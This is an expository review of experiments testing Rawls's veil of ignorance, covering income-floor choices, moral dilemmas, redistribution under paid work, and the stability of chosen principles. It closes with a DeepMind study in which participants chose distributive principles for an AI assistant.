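How high a group sets the floor should be a more sensitive sign of caution than which principle it chooses, because a more cautious group would want more insurance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found a strong link between the height of the floor and members' attitudes to redistribution, so political values, and not just fear of a bad draw, probably influenced how much protection people wanted. But people may also favour redistribution because they fear being poor.

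## How the options on offer change the answer

People's choices behind a veil also depend on the options they are given. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered named principles. Hörisch offered a list of distributions with the payoffs worked out, and psychologists have offered actions, such as pushing one person off a bridge to save five others. Participants choosing between two actions cannot vote for a floor constraint, though it can win when they vote on principles.

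### The price of a higher floor

In the sample distributions that Frohlich and Oppenheimer showed participants, the one with the highest average income always had the lowest floor. In the first paid situation, for instance, raising the floor from $6,000 to $13,000 lowered average income by $7,000. A student who worked through several such examples might well conclude that both simple principles are extreme and that the sensible answer lies between them.

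The samples also made the compromise look cheap. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, calculated the averages in the booklet's sample problem on the assumption that all five income classes are equally likely. Three of the four distributions matter here:

| Distribution | Principle that selects it | Floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximise the average | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 3 | Floor constraint of $14,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
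| 4 | Maximise the floor | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the floor by $2,000 and lowers the average by $400, or 20 cents for each dollar added to the floor. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the floor by only $1,000 and lowers the average by $3,000, or $3 for each dollar added. If distribution 4 had had an average of $21,000, the second move would have lowered the average by only $200, and some of the people who wanted a floor constraint might have preferred to maximise the floor.

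Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that groups who saw no such samples made similar choices. The sessions with paid work fit this reply. Those groups did not make the four individual choices, but they adopted a floor constraint about as often as the standard groups that reached agreement. The samples therefore probably did not create the preference for a floor, but they may have strengthened it. Students who see no samples may also assume that a higher floor costs the rest of society a good deal. To find out how much this cost matters, an experimenter would have to vary it, for example by showing some groups samples in which the highest floor costs very little.

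### When equality costs nothing

Wolf and Lenger also ran their own experiment to see whether people accept unequal incomes when they largely inherit them. They divided 34 students into one group of 16 and two groups of nine. Each group discussed four schemes, each a list of incomes, and chose one by majority vote. Scheme A was the most unequal, and scheme D paid everyone the same. The students then did arithmetic problems or a word puzzle, and whoever scored highest received the highest income in the chosen scheme.

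The groups went through this twice. In the second round, students "inherited" 80 per cent of their income from the first. If *Y*₁ is the income a student earned in the first round and *Y*₂ the income from the second, the total was

$$Y_1+(0.8Y_1+0.2Y_2)=1.8Y_1+0.2Y_2$$

So the first vote carried nine times the weight of the second. All three groups chose equal pay in the first round and the most unequal scheme in the second. Even a student who came last in the second round earned at least nine-tenths of what they would have earned with equal pay in both rounds. One economics student said the group had more or less copied a welfare state, in which everyone has a minimum and then earns according to performance.

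Wolf and Lenger suggest that this result realises Rawls's difference principle, but it looks more like a floor constraint. The incomes in each scheme were fixed, so the unequal scheme could not make the worst-off student any richer, and maximin would have selected equal pay both times. In interviews, students defended the inequality by saying that people need incentives to work, but that argument was about the real economy.

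The experiment can't show whether inheritance made the students more egalitarian, because every group faced it. Choosing a more equal scheme also doesn't seem to have lowered average income, since Wolf and Lenger write that they still need a version in which average income falls from scheme A to scheme D. The change of mind in the second round has several possible explanations. By then the students knew how well they had done, and some treated the round as a bit of fun because so little money depended on it.

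### When equality pays

Teng and colleagues more deliberately changed how much people had to give up for equality. They argue that earlier experiments did not test the difference principle properly because they distributed money, while Rawls was concerned with primary goods in general. Leaving a laboratory with a few dollars less does not stop anyone from doing anything later, so they designed a laboratory version of a primary good.

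After dividing some points, students at National Taiwan University could earn more by moving sliders on a screen to exactly the halfway mark. Some saw a number showing the slider's position, and the others had to judge it by eye. In two-minute practice rounds, students completed an average of 12.7 sliders with the number and 5.6 without it. Each slider was worth 30 points, so students who saw the number could expect to earn more.

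The students first chose behind a veil from the same 13 divisions Hörisch had used, on a larger scale. The most unequal division gave one person 240 points and the other nothing, and the equal division gave them 80 each. In some sessions, the researchers set a threshold, and anyone whose share fell below it had to move the sliders without the number.

With no threshold, 10 of 70 students (14 per cent) chose the equal division. With a threshold of 75 points, 33 of 61 students (54 per cent) chose the equal division, which was then the only one that let both people see the number. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that people follow the difference principle when losing a primary good would be costly.

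But the threshold also changed which division had the highest average. The table combines the points from the division with what an average student could expect to earn from the sliders, based on the practice results.

| | 240 and 0 | 80 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the division | 120 | 80 |
| Average from sliders, no threshold | 381 | 381 |
| Total, no threshold | 501 | 461 |
| Average from sliders, threshold of 75 | 275 | 381 |
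| Total, threshold of 75 | 395 | 461 |

With the threshold, equal division gives both the best worst outcome and the highest average. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore take it, as would a gambler, whether cautious or greedy, so the 54 per cent is no evidence for Rawls over Harsanyi. Teng and colleagues count the match with expected utility in Rawls's favour, because he thought self-interested people would rationally choose the difference principle. This is a fair reading of Rawls's aim, but it removes the disagreement that most experimenters were trying to settle.

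Another version used a threshold of 35 points, which separates the two theories better. A division of 160 and 40 then let both people see the number, and it had a higher average than the equal division. Expected utility helped to explain students' choices here, and the equal division had no special appeal beyond what expected utility explained. Support for the 160 and 40 division rose from 11 to 21 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

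In a later version with 128 other students, Teng and colleagues dropped the threshold and let students divide the primary good itself, this time a margin of error that made the sliders easier. When a choice affected only these margins, 14 of 40 students (35 per cent) chose the equal division, compared with 8 of 38 (21 per cent) when it affected only money. The gap is suggestive at best. When the students who had started with money later divided the margins, 66 per cent of them chose equality. So the order of the questions seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of good.

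### Dilemmas in which somebody loses either way

Seven experiments with moral dilemmas, involving 6,261 participants in total, seem to give the opposite result. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that people who had reasoned from behind a veil were more willing to sacrifice one person for the sake of several. The researchers registered their plans for four of the experiments in advance.

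The best-known dilemma in the study is the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing is wrong. Before giving their opinion, participants in the veil group imagined they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. They would have a five in six chance of living if the person was pushed, and a one in six chance otherwise. They said what they would want for purely selfish reasons, and then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They were more likely to approve of pushing than the control group, which judged only the ordinary version.

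The researchers found the same pattern in a dilemma about whether one hospital patient or nine others should receive oxygen, and in one about whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. They also included a choice with real money. As The Ladders reports, American participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity in India, where it would cure two people of blindness, or to one in the United States, where it would cure one. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants in the veil group first imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American. They were then more likely to choose the Indian charity.

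The effects in the follow-up studies on ventilators were moderate. Huang and colleagues asked whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old rather than to a 65-year-old who arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. In the first study, with 414 participants, 66 per cent of the veil group and 53 per cent of the control group approved. In a repeat with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent, so the odds of approving were 1.4 times as high in the veil group. These figures exclude people who failed a comprehension check, and more people failed it in the veil group. With everyone included, the gap was eight or nine percentage points in both studies.

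Nearly all of the change in the second study came from people over 30:

| Age of participant | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The veil group included only 37 people aged 60 or over, so the last figure is rough. The imagined veil was also imperfect, since answers still differed by age. When participants said what they would want if they had an even chance of being either patient, 83 per cent of the youngest group chose the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of the oldest.

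### Why this does not contradict maximin

In a 2017 conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman described their early results as "Contrary to the Rawlsian account". In a later chapter, *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that the findings support consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right.

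The dilemmas don't test maximin against the average principle, however. In the footbridge case, someone dies whatever the participant chooses. Suppose that living has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0. If *k* of the *n* people survive, then

$$\text{lowest utility}=0\quad\text{whenever }k<n,\qquad \text{average utility}=\frac{k}{n}$$

Both options have the same lowest utility, so maximin doesn't rank one above the other. Only the odds of survival differ, and a participant who follows maximin and uses those odds to break the tie will want the larger number saved. So will a participant who follows leximin and compares the second-worst positions next, because the person in that position dies if nobody pushes and lives if somebody does.

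The other dilemmas have a similar structure:

| Dilemma | Option that does more good | Other option | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 5 in 6 chance of living | 1 in 6 chance of living | Death in both |
| Self-driving car | 9 in 10 chance of living | 1 in 10 chance of living | Death in both |
| Charity | 2 in 3 chance of a cure | 1 in 3 chance of a cure | Blindness in both |
| Ventilator | Even chance of dying at 65 or at 80 | Even chance of dying at 25 or at 80 | Death at 65 instead of at 25 |

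The ventilator case is the exception, because its worst outcomes differ when measured by length of life. Maximin then favours giving the ventilator to the younger patient, which is also the choice participants moved towards. This choice raises the shorter life from 25 years to 65 and the average from 52.5 years to 72.5. A Rawlsian could also favour the Indian charity because a blind person in India is likely to be poorer than one in the United States.

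To separate the theories, a dilemma would need one option that is terrible for someone and another that spreads a larger total of milder harm over many people. Participants in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* faced choices of this kind, but not behind a veil.

The findings count against the expectation that a veil would make people refuse to trade one life for several. But Rawls designed the veil for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for emergencies. People choosing a general rule might also consider what living under it would be like, such as whether they could stand on a bridge without fear of being pushed.

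### What the veil adds to a dilemma

Imagining being each person in a dilemma also requires thinking about numbers, probabilities and other people's points of view. To test whether these alone could explain the effect, Huang and colleagues ran a 735-person experiment about self-driving cars. They gave the comparison group the reverse of the fair odds, a nine in ten chance of being the passenger and a one in ten chance of being a pedestrian. The veil group was still more likely to approve of sacrificing the passenger, and the researchers concluded that impartial thinking made the difference.

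This is good evidence that the odds matter. It is less clear how much of the gap came from the veil, because the reversed odds gave the comparison group a selfish reason to save the passenger. Both groups may also have wanted their second answer to match their first. Any such wish did not determine every answer in the second ventilator study, where 77 per cent of the veil group wanted the younger patient saved when they considered only their own interests, and 61 per cent then called saving the younger patient morally acceptable.

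Other researchers have found that people's answers also depend on how a dilemma presents their positions. *Moral Decision Making*, a 2021 review, describes work on self-driving cars in which participants who saw the situation as both the passenger and a pedestrian preferred to save more people, while those who saw only the passenger's side were more torn. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) compared a veil modelled on Rawls with one modelled on Harsanyi. Veil reasoning affected people's moral judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. People were also less willing to save the larger number when they were personally involved.

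A study of vaccine research found the opposite effect. PsyPost's *New study reveals how intellectual humility influences existentially relevant moral decisions* describes how Van Tongeren and colleagues asked 1,032 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong about trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers with COVID-19. Those who first imagined taking part in such a trial, with an even chance of receiving the vaccine or a placebo, supported the trials less than those who simply judged them. The researchers called this exercise a veil of ignorance, but it covered only the volunteers, who bear the risk, and not the many people outside the trial whom a vaccine might save. A veil makes people consider only the positions they could end up in, so an experimenter who leaves out the beneficiaries can expect less support for the greater good.

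Behind the veil, participants in the footbridge case compare two chances of staying alive instead of judging an act of killing, as they do in the ordinary version. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal care, respondents had to send a lifeboat to either five people or one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five without a veil. The veil can therefore change answers most in dilemmas where something else, such as a rule against killing or a concern for one's own age group, competes with saving more people.

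### Opportunity and liberty

Most experimenters have tested the difference principle without the principles that Rawls ranked above it. *Decisions behind the veil* (Bruner 2018) added fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with similar talents and motivation have similar chances of reaching desirable positions. The experiment could also detect a lexical ranking, in which a lower principle matters only when options tie on the higher one.

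Bruner's participants widely supported both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, and they ranked utilitarianism first. Rawls ranked them the other way around, since he would not allow a society to deny people fair opportunities in order to increase total welfare. This result therefore challenges Rawls more directly than the popularity of an income floor does. But a strict ranking implies that people would give up any amount of opportunity for the smallest gain in welfare. An experiment can show only that they accepted the particular trade-offs on offer, and larger losses of opportunity might have changed their minds.

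Rawls's first principle, equal basic liberties, is harder to test in a laboratory. Experimenters can't make participants serfs, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants imagined a democratic society whose liberties were already secure. Their choices therefore left out the danger of slavery or serfdom, one of Rawls's main reasons for caution. A person willing to risk a low income for a higher average might refuse to risk losing the vote. That refusal would not show that they accept the difference principle, because a floor constraint combined with equal liberties would protect the vote just as well.

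An experimenter who added liberties would also have to decide which ones to list. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* notes that Rawls gives liberty priority but weakens people's claim to what their labour produces so that society can redistribute income. Listing a right to keep everything one earns as a basic liberty would rule out both the difference principle and a tax-funded income floor before anyone voted.

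These omissions limit what researchers can compare. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) offered participants only two principles for an AI assistant: helping the worst-off or maximising the group's total. Some participants may have wanted a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total, but they could not choose it. The percentage who chose to help the worst-off therefore can't be compared with the single group in 81 that chose to maximise the floor when a floor constraint was also available. Comparisons are safer when researchers keep the same options and change one thing at a time. With the same 13 divisions and no threshold, Teng and colleagues found almost the same support for equal division in Taiwan as Hörisch had found in Germany. The much higher support with a threshold of 75 points therefore probably reflects the threshold and not a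 difference between the two groups of students.

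## Discussion, agreement and life under the chosen principle

In Rawls's original position, discussion changes nobody's mind, because the parties all find the same arguments convincing. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted discussion to make a difference in their experiments. If participants left with the opinions they had brought, the experiments would be little more than an opinion poll, and the researchers did not think a theory of justice should rest on one. So they recorded how participants ranked the four principles, and how sure they were, before and after the group discussion. In some sessions, participants also worked and paid tax under the chosen principle, which tested whether they still supported it once they knew what it cost them.

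### How people changed their minds

Between first reading the principles and starting the discussion, 119 of 414 participants (29 per cent) changed which principle they ranked first. Maximising the average gained the most first places, rising from 83 to 106. Most participants spent part of this stage choosing principles individually for money.

The discussion moved people in the other direction. The table covers the 409 people who ranked the principles just before the discussion and again just after the group's decision.

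| Principle ranked first | Before | Moved to it | Moved away | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 236 | 65 | 14 | 287 |
| Maximise the average | 105 | 12 | 40 | 77 |
| Range constraint | 39 | 11 | 22 | 28 |
| Maximise the floor | 29 | 5 | 17 | 17 |

Only 6 per cent of those who had favoured a floor constraint abandoned it, compared with 38 per cent for maximising the average and well over half for each of the other two principles. Maximising the average remained fairly popular as a second or third choice, and its average score hardly fell when Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored all four places in the rankings.

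Participants' average confidence also rose, from 3.79 to 3.97 on the five-point scale; 100 people became surer and 32 less sure. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were approaching reflective equilibrium, but participants may have felt surer simply because four other people had just agreed with them.

The floor constraint was also the majority's favourite before the discussions began. By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the groups would have ended up with a floor constraint if the experimenters had skipped the discussions, put these 409 people into random groups of five, and adopted the principle that most members of each group ranked first, drawing lots to break ties. In the real experiments, 78 per cent of groups chose one. The discussions persuaded many individuals, but the overall result was close to what a vote without discussion would have produced.

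### Unanimity as a compromise

Of the 76 groups that reached a unanimous decision, only five began the session with all five members sharing the same first choice. Only 20 (26 per cent) adopted a principle that every member preferred. In each of the other 56, at least one member agreed to a principle that was not their favourite.

The voting rule required such concessions. A principle had to win unanimously against each alternative, so a group could adopt a floor constraint only if members who liked maximising the average best voted against their favourite. If everyone had voted for the principle they ranked higher in each pair, only groups whose members shared a favourite could have reached a decision.

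The figure of 26 per cent makes the disagreement sound wider than it was. If each person had a three in four chance of preferring the group's principle, independently of the others, the chance that all five would prefer it is

$$0.75^5\approx 0.24$$

A group could easily contain a dissenter even though most people got the principle they wanted. Frohlich and Oppenheimer say that Rawls also expected a workable political consensus without complete agreement on a principle. That kind of consensus describes their groups well, but not the parties in Rawls's original position, who have no differences to compromise over.

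Groups needed time to compromise. Experimenters in Warsaw asked groups to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. Seven of the 20 groups there failed to agree. In North America, any member could ask for more discussion after a failed vote, and all 63 groups that needed unanimity reached it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer write that unanimity was always achieved in the 76 cases without a time limit, but 76 is the total number of groups that agreed, including 13 in Warsaw. The correct figure, 63 out of 63, still supports their point.

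The extra time gave people a chance to hear new arguments and negotiate over the income floor, but it may also have let a stubborn member wear the others down. Someone who wanted to go home could help end the session sooner by giving in. The secret ballot meant dissenters did not have to explain themselves, though a single dissenting vote could block everyone else.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that how a discussion went sometimes affected the result, as when the participant who reasoned like "some kind of god" won a group over, or when another group decided to share its earnings equally. They treat these cases as disturbances in an otherwise reliable process. But a persuasive speaker could just as easily have led a group to a floor constraint, and the outcome would not have seemed unusual.

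### Principles that participants did not choose

In ten groups, the experimenters imposed a floor constraint of $9,900 a year, the average from earlier sessions, and participants neither discussed it nor voted on it. Of the 50 people in these groups, 25 ranked the floor constraint first before the experimenters announced it, and the same number did so afterwards. Their confidence fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

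Frohlich and Oppenheimer used these sessions to check whether participants were following hints from the experimenters. Announcing a floor constraint was about as strong a hint as they could give, yet support for the constraint did not rise. They conclude that people do not change their preferences without discussion and choice.

Individuals changed their rankings more than the totals show, however. Where the experimenters imposed the floor constraint, ten of the 50 people (20 per cent) changed their first choice, close to the 23 per cent who did so in the discussion groups. Some of these changes were probably noise, since a person who likes two principles about equally may rank them differently on different occasions. But the direction of the changes differed. Among those who had not ranked the floor constraint first, 38 per cent switched to it in the discussion groups, compared with 16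 per cent (four out of 25) where it was imposed.

### Correcting spelling for pay

A person may favour an income floor while everyone's position is unknown, then resent it when the tax comes out of their own wages. Frohlich and Oppenheimer connect this worry with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that people are entitled to what they earn and that redistribution violates their rights. They turned his objection into a testable prediction, which they call the alienation hypothesis: people will become less satisfied with a principle they chose impartially once they experience redistribution.

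They tested it with 18 groups that had chosen a principle and the ten that had not. Participants corrected spelling mistakes in difficult passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Each passage contained about twenty mistakes, and participants had four minutes to find them. They earned 25 cents for each of the first four corrections, $1.50 for each of the next four, and $3 for each one after that.

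The experimenters converted these earnings into yearly incomes, counting 25 cents as $2,080. They taxed people above the floor to top up the incomes of those below it, and told participants what they had earned and what they would take home. Participants then ranked the principles again and rated their satisfaction with the one in force. They went through this three times.

The results were evidence against the alienation hypothesis. Of 105 people, 68 ranked the floor constraint first before they started work and 66 did so at the end. First-place rankings for maximising the average, which would have meant no taxes, rose from 20 to 24. Average satisfaction rose from 3.80 to 3.85 on a five-point scale. Among the 101 people with enough answers to compare, 21 ended up more satisfied, 18 less satisfied, and the rest unchanged.

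People who paid the taxes were no less satisfied than those who received the money. Taxpayers' satisfaction was 3.98 before the work and 4.00 after it, while recipients' rose from 3.57 to 3.71, so recipients were already less satisfied before anyone had earned or lost anything. These results count only against the prediction that people will turn against redistribution when they have to pay for it. They do not refute Nozick's argument, which concerned rights, because a tax could violate people's rights without making them unhappy.

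The tax was usually too light to test even that prediction severely. At the experimenters' rate of exchange, a floor of $9,900 a year guaranteed each person $1.19 a round. Consider a group whose members make 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 corrections, which is close to the average number in the first round:

| Corrections | Earned | Top-up needed to reach $1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.69 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $0.19 |
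| 6 | $4.00 | None |
| 8 | $7.00 | None |
| 9 | $10.00 | None |

The three best spellers earn $21 between them and pay 88 cents in tax, or about 4 per cent. Many people would accept that. The tax would be heavier in a group that had one good speller and several poor ones, or that had chosen a high floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that the transfers were sometimes sizable, but they do not compare satisfaction under light and heavy taxes.

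They also asked participants to rank the kinds of principle but not to say how high the floor should now be. A good speller could keep ranking the floor constraint first while wishing the group had set the floor at $5,000 instead of $10,000. Support was most likely to weaken over the level of the floor, since groups had disagreed far more about that than about having one. Participants also could not vote again, so an unhappy one could only record a lower score.

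A pilot session showed how support might collapse. After the first round, a very productive participant was appalled to learn that another member had not corrected any mistakes. When the second round began, he put down his pencil and stared at the low scorer. After about a minute, he could see that the other person was reading the text and trying hard, so he picked up his pencil and worked furiously for the rest of the round. He was apparently willing to support someone who could not spell as long as that person tried. In a society of millions, taxpayers cannot watch recipients work, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer think this helps explain why welfare is so much more contentious outside the laboratory.

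### Did choosing the principle make people work harder?

Output rose in these sessions, mostly among people who had helped choose their principle or who agreed with it, although economists often warn that redistribution discourages work. The table gives the average number of corrections per person.

| Participants | Number | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chose the principle | 85 | 5.82 | 7.02 |
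| Experimenters imposed it | 50 | 5.70 | 6.02 |
| Recipients, chosen principle | 38 | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients, imposed principle | 21 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxpayers, chosen principle | 47 | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers, imposed principle | 29 | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Agreed with the principle | 66 | 5.42 | 6.92 |
| Disagreed with it | 34 | 5.24 | 5.03 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that democratic choice makes people more productive, especially those at the bottom. They point out that recipients could have relaxed and taken home the same amount, yet those who had taken part in choosing worked harder.

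This is only partly true of the incentives. With a floor of $9,900, someone who made zero to four corrections took home $1.19 regardless. But a fifth correction raised their earnings to $2.50, so a person who usually found three or four mistakes had a good selfish reason to look for one or two more. Recipients under an imposed floor had the same incentive and did not improve, so the pay scale cannot account for the whole difference, but the incentive does make the extra effort weaker evidence of a sense of responsibility.

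Recipients in the groups that chose their own rule may also have been a different kind of worker from recipients under the imposed floor. Only eleven groups, with 55 members, had chosen a floor constraint without qualifications, so the 85 people in the first row must include some who worked under other rules. A range constraint or a high floor can make a fairly productive person a recipient.

For participants as a whole, the evidence for an effect of choice is suggestive. Output rose significantly only in the groups that chose their principle, but this does not show that they differed significantly from the other groups. In the last round, the gap between them was one correction, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if choice had no effect. That calculation also treats participants as independent, although people in the same group had shared a discussion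 and a principle.

The researchers also did not assign people at random to agree or disagree. Those who agreed may have been enjoying the session more or have been more cooperative from the start. The difference between those who agreed and those who disagreed still matters when judging a compromise, because a member who gave way to reach unanimity may later put in less effort than one who was persuaded.

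Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede a more basic flaw in the design. The groups that chose a principle also discussed it, while the other groups had no discussion. The researchers therefore can't separate the effect of choosing from the effects of discussing justice or merely talking to the other participants before starting work. They argue against the last possibility because the two sets of groups performed almost equally well in the first round, when any team spirit from the discussion should have been strongest. But team spirit could also show up later, when people are tired of the task and need a reason to continue. In their concluding chapter, the researchers attribute the lasting support for the floor to social bonding during the discussion and choice. A better design would let some groups discuss the principles before the experimenters imposed one, and have others discuss an unrelated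 subject.

The same difficulty affects the results on confidence and satisfaction. During the work rounds, confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 in groups that had decided unanimously but stayed at 4.04 in those that had used majority rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that unanimity caused the rise, but only five groups used majority rule, and their members were more confident at the start. Participants under an imposed principle were less satisfied than the others at first, averaging 3.33 against 3.94, but had nearly caught up by the end. However, only 15 of them answered the question before the first task, while 42 answered it after the last, so the increase may partly reflect a change in who answered.

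### When people can vote again

A tougher test of support is to let people reconsider the distribution once they know their own status. Vuletich, Gray and Payne (2023) ran this test in *People's Preferences for Inequality Respond Instantly to Changes in Status*, in two experiments with 138 participants. People first voted behind a veil on how to distribute rewards in a small simulated society. A game of chance then gave each of them a status, and they voted again as it changed over five rounds.

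Behind the veil, participants preferred an unequal distribution that favoured the top position. Once they knew their status, those at the top were content with what they had chosen, while those at the bottom wanted more equality. People changed their minds about the right amount of inequality when they moved up or down. When inequality in the society grew, high- and low-status participants disagreed more, and those at the bottom were especially likely to demand more equality.

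The economics blog post *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance*, from Marginal Revolution, concludes that people behind a veil choose greater inequality, "Contra Rawls", and that their choice deserves ethical weight. It adds that the demands we should examine for selfish motives are those for equality. The preference for inequality counts somewhat against maximin if the inequality did not help those at the bottom, but Rawls allows inequalities that do. People may also have chosen inequality because they liked the idea of a big prize in a game of chance.

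The second point treats the two sides unequally. Participants at the top had as strong a selfish reason to defend the distribution as those at the bottom had to attack it. Their interests happened to match what everyone had preferred behind the veil, so nobody can tell from their answers whether they were impartial. A better sign of impartiality would be a person at the bottom who still defended the original choice, or a person at the top who asked for less.

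These participants changed their minds much more readily than the spelling correctors did. One likely reason is that they voted on the distribution itself, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked only about types of principle. The spelling correctors had also usually argued for a principle and agreed on it with four other people, and most of them probably lost little through taxes. Bjerk's students, who also chose an amount, behaved more like those in the simulated society and proposed much more extreme rates of redistribution when they knew their earnings. Another test of support is to ask people to choose between the same principles again after they learn their position, as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* does with principles for an AI assistant.

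### Stating a principle and paying for it

A person can decide behind a veil what they think is right, before agreeing with anybody else, and then find out whether they will have to pay for it. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, studied whether this changes how people behave. In the main task, one participant, the dictator, made 36 choices that affected their own payoff and a passive recipient's. Each time, the dictator could take the more profitable option or give up 10 tokens to change the recipient's payoff.

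In half of the choices, giving up tokens increased what the recipient received. In the other half, it destroyed some of the recipient's money, which could appeal to a dictator who was poorer than the recipient and wanted equality. Dictators knew their role when they made these choices, but the experimenter had asked some participants for their moral opinions before anyone knew who would be a dictator and who a recipient.

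Dictators who had stated a moral opinion were willing to give up 92 per cent more money than those who had not, but not all for the same reason. Judging by their moral opinions, 47 per cent of the dictators favoured the largest total, 18 per cent favoured helping the worse-off person, 18 per cent favoured equality, and 14 per cent thought it right to be selfish. As a result, the choices of those who had stated an opinion were 33 per cent more polarised, or further apart. Men's choices moved towards a larger total and women's towards equality.

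Kurschilgen explains this with a simple model in which a person compromises between three things: the most profitable action *a*_C, the usual behaviour of their group *a*_N, and the action they think morally right *a*_M. If α, β and γ measure how much each of these matters, the person chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$U(a)=-\alpha(a-a_C)^2-\beta(a-a_N)^2-\gamma(a-a_M)^2$$

The best choice is a weighted average of the three. Now take two people who are alike except that one thinks *x* is right and the other thinks *y* is. The distance between their choices is

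$$|a_X^*-a_Y^*|=\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma}\,|x-y|$$

Suppose two people's ideals are 60 points apart, with α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 1. Their choices will be 15 points apart. If moral reflection doubles γ, their choices will be 24 points apart, because both people move away from their shared selfish choice and towards their separate ideals.

The model also implies that people will become less polarised if they care more about doing what others do. To test this, Kurschilgen told some dictators what most earlier dictators had chosen, which was usually the selfish option. The information had no significant effect on how selfish or polarised their choices were, and stating a moral opinion made almost as much difference among dictators who received it as among those who didn't.

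In the discussions that Frohlich and Oppenheimer organised, by contrast, people's rankings moved closer together. This may be because each group had to find a principle that all five members would vote for, whereas Kurschilgen's dictators thought about justice and acted on their own, without having to accommodate anyone else's ideal. The need to reach agreement may therefore matter more for producing it than moral reflection behind a veil, at least when people begin with different ideas of fairness.

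Dictators behaved more selfishly than their stated opinions suggested when they had to pay for their ideals, but they did not switch to a different ideal. Someone who favoured equality gave up less for it than they had said was right, but did not come to favour the largest total instead. People's rankings and opinions can thus remain stable while they do less to live up to them, so an experimenter measuring stability needs to observe what people do as well as what they endorse.

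### What stability means for Rawls

Rawls called a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under institutions that follow it come to want to uphold those institutions, which is a more demanding standard than steady approval. In his account, children first become attached to parents who love them. They later learn to trust friends and associates who do their share, and eventually acquire a sense of justice that no longer depends on ties to particular people. This sense of justice must usually be strong enough to overcome the temptation to take advantage of others.

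The parties in the original position must also consider whether they could keep their agreement even if they turned out to be the worst off. The agreement is permanent and affects their whole lives, so they should not accept terms they might find unbearable. Rawls called the difficulties of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. He thought they counted against the principle of utility, under which people who already have the least could have to accept even less so that others can have more.

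In his later work, Rawls returned to the idea of combining a guaranteed minimum with the highest average, which is very close to the floor constraint. He accepted that a decent minimum could keep the poorest people from becoming desperate enough to rebel, but he worried that they might still feel left out and lose interest in public life. He expected the difference principle to do better, because under it the better-off could gain only in ways that also benefited the worst-off.

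The work sessions tested very little of this. Participants spent about twelve minutes correcting spelling, and the poorest of them lost nothing that would matter the next day. They had not grown up under the principle or watched their children start life with less than other people's children. The experimenters also deducted the tax before paying anyone, so the sessions did not test whether people would comply if they could cheat.

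Frohlich and Oppenheimer do not claim to have tested Rawls's full idea of stability. They acknowledge that enthusiasm might fade over a longer period, that people might invest less if they expected to pay tax on the returns, and that participants might have reacted differently if they had received their full wages and then had to hand some back. They cite Israeli kibbutzim and cooperative businesses as evidence that larger groups can sustain similar arrangements for years, but add that these groups' success may be short-lived.

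## Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, by Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, reports five online studies of 2,508 people recruited in the United Kingdom. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help some members of a group more than others. Behind a veil, most told the assistant to help those who started with the least. Participants who already knew their own position were less likely to do so.

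Iason Gabriel, one of the team, had suggested this use of the veil in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). People hold many reasonable but conflicting moral views, and a developer who built AI around one of them would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel therefore proposed asking which principles people would choose if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He expected them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. Somewhat more tentatively, he expected them to want humans to be able to control it. He also thought they might object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might even insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The studies tested only this idea about distribution.

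### The harvesting game

Each participant joined a group of four, whose members earned a bonus by harvesting trees in separate fields. Some fields had many more trees than others, and the researchers assigned the fields at random. An AI assistant also harvested trees, and whatever it collected in a field counted towards that member's bonus. In all but one of the studies, participants believed the other three members were people, but they were computer-controlled players.

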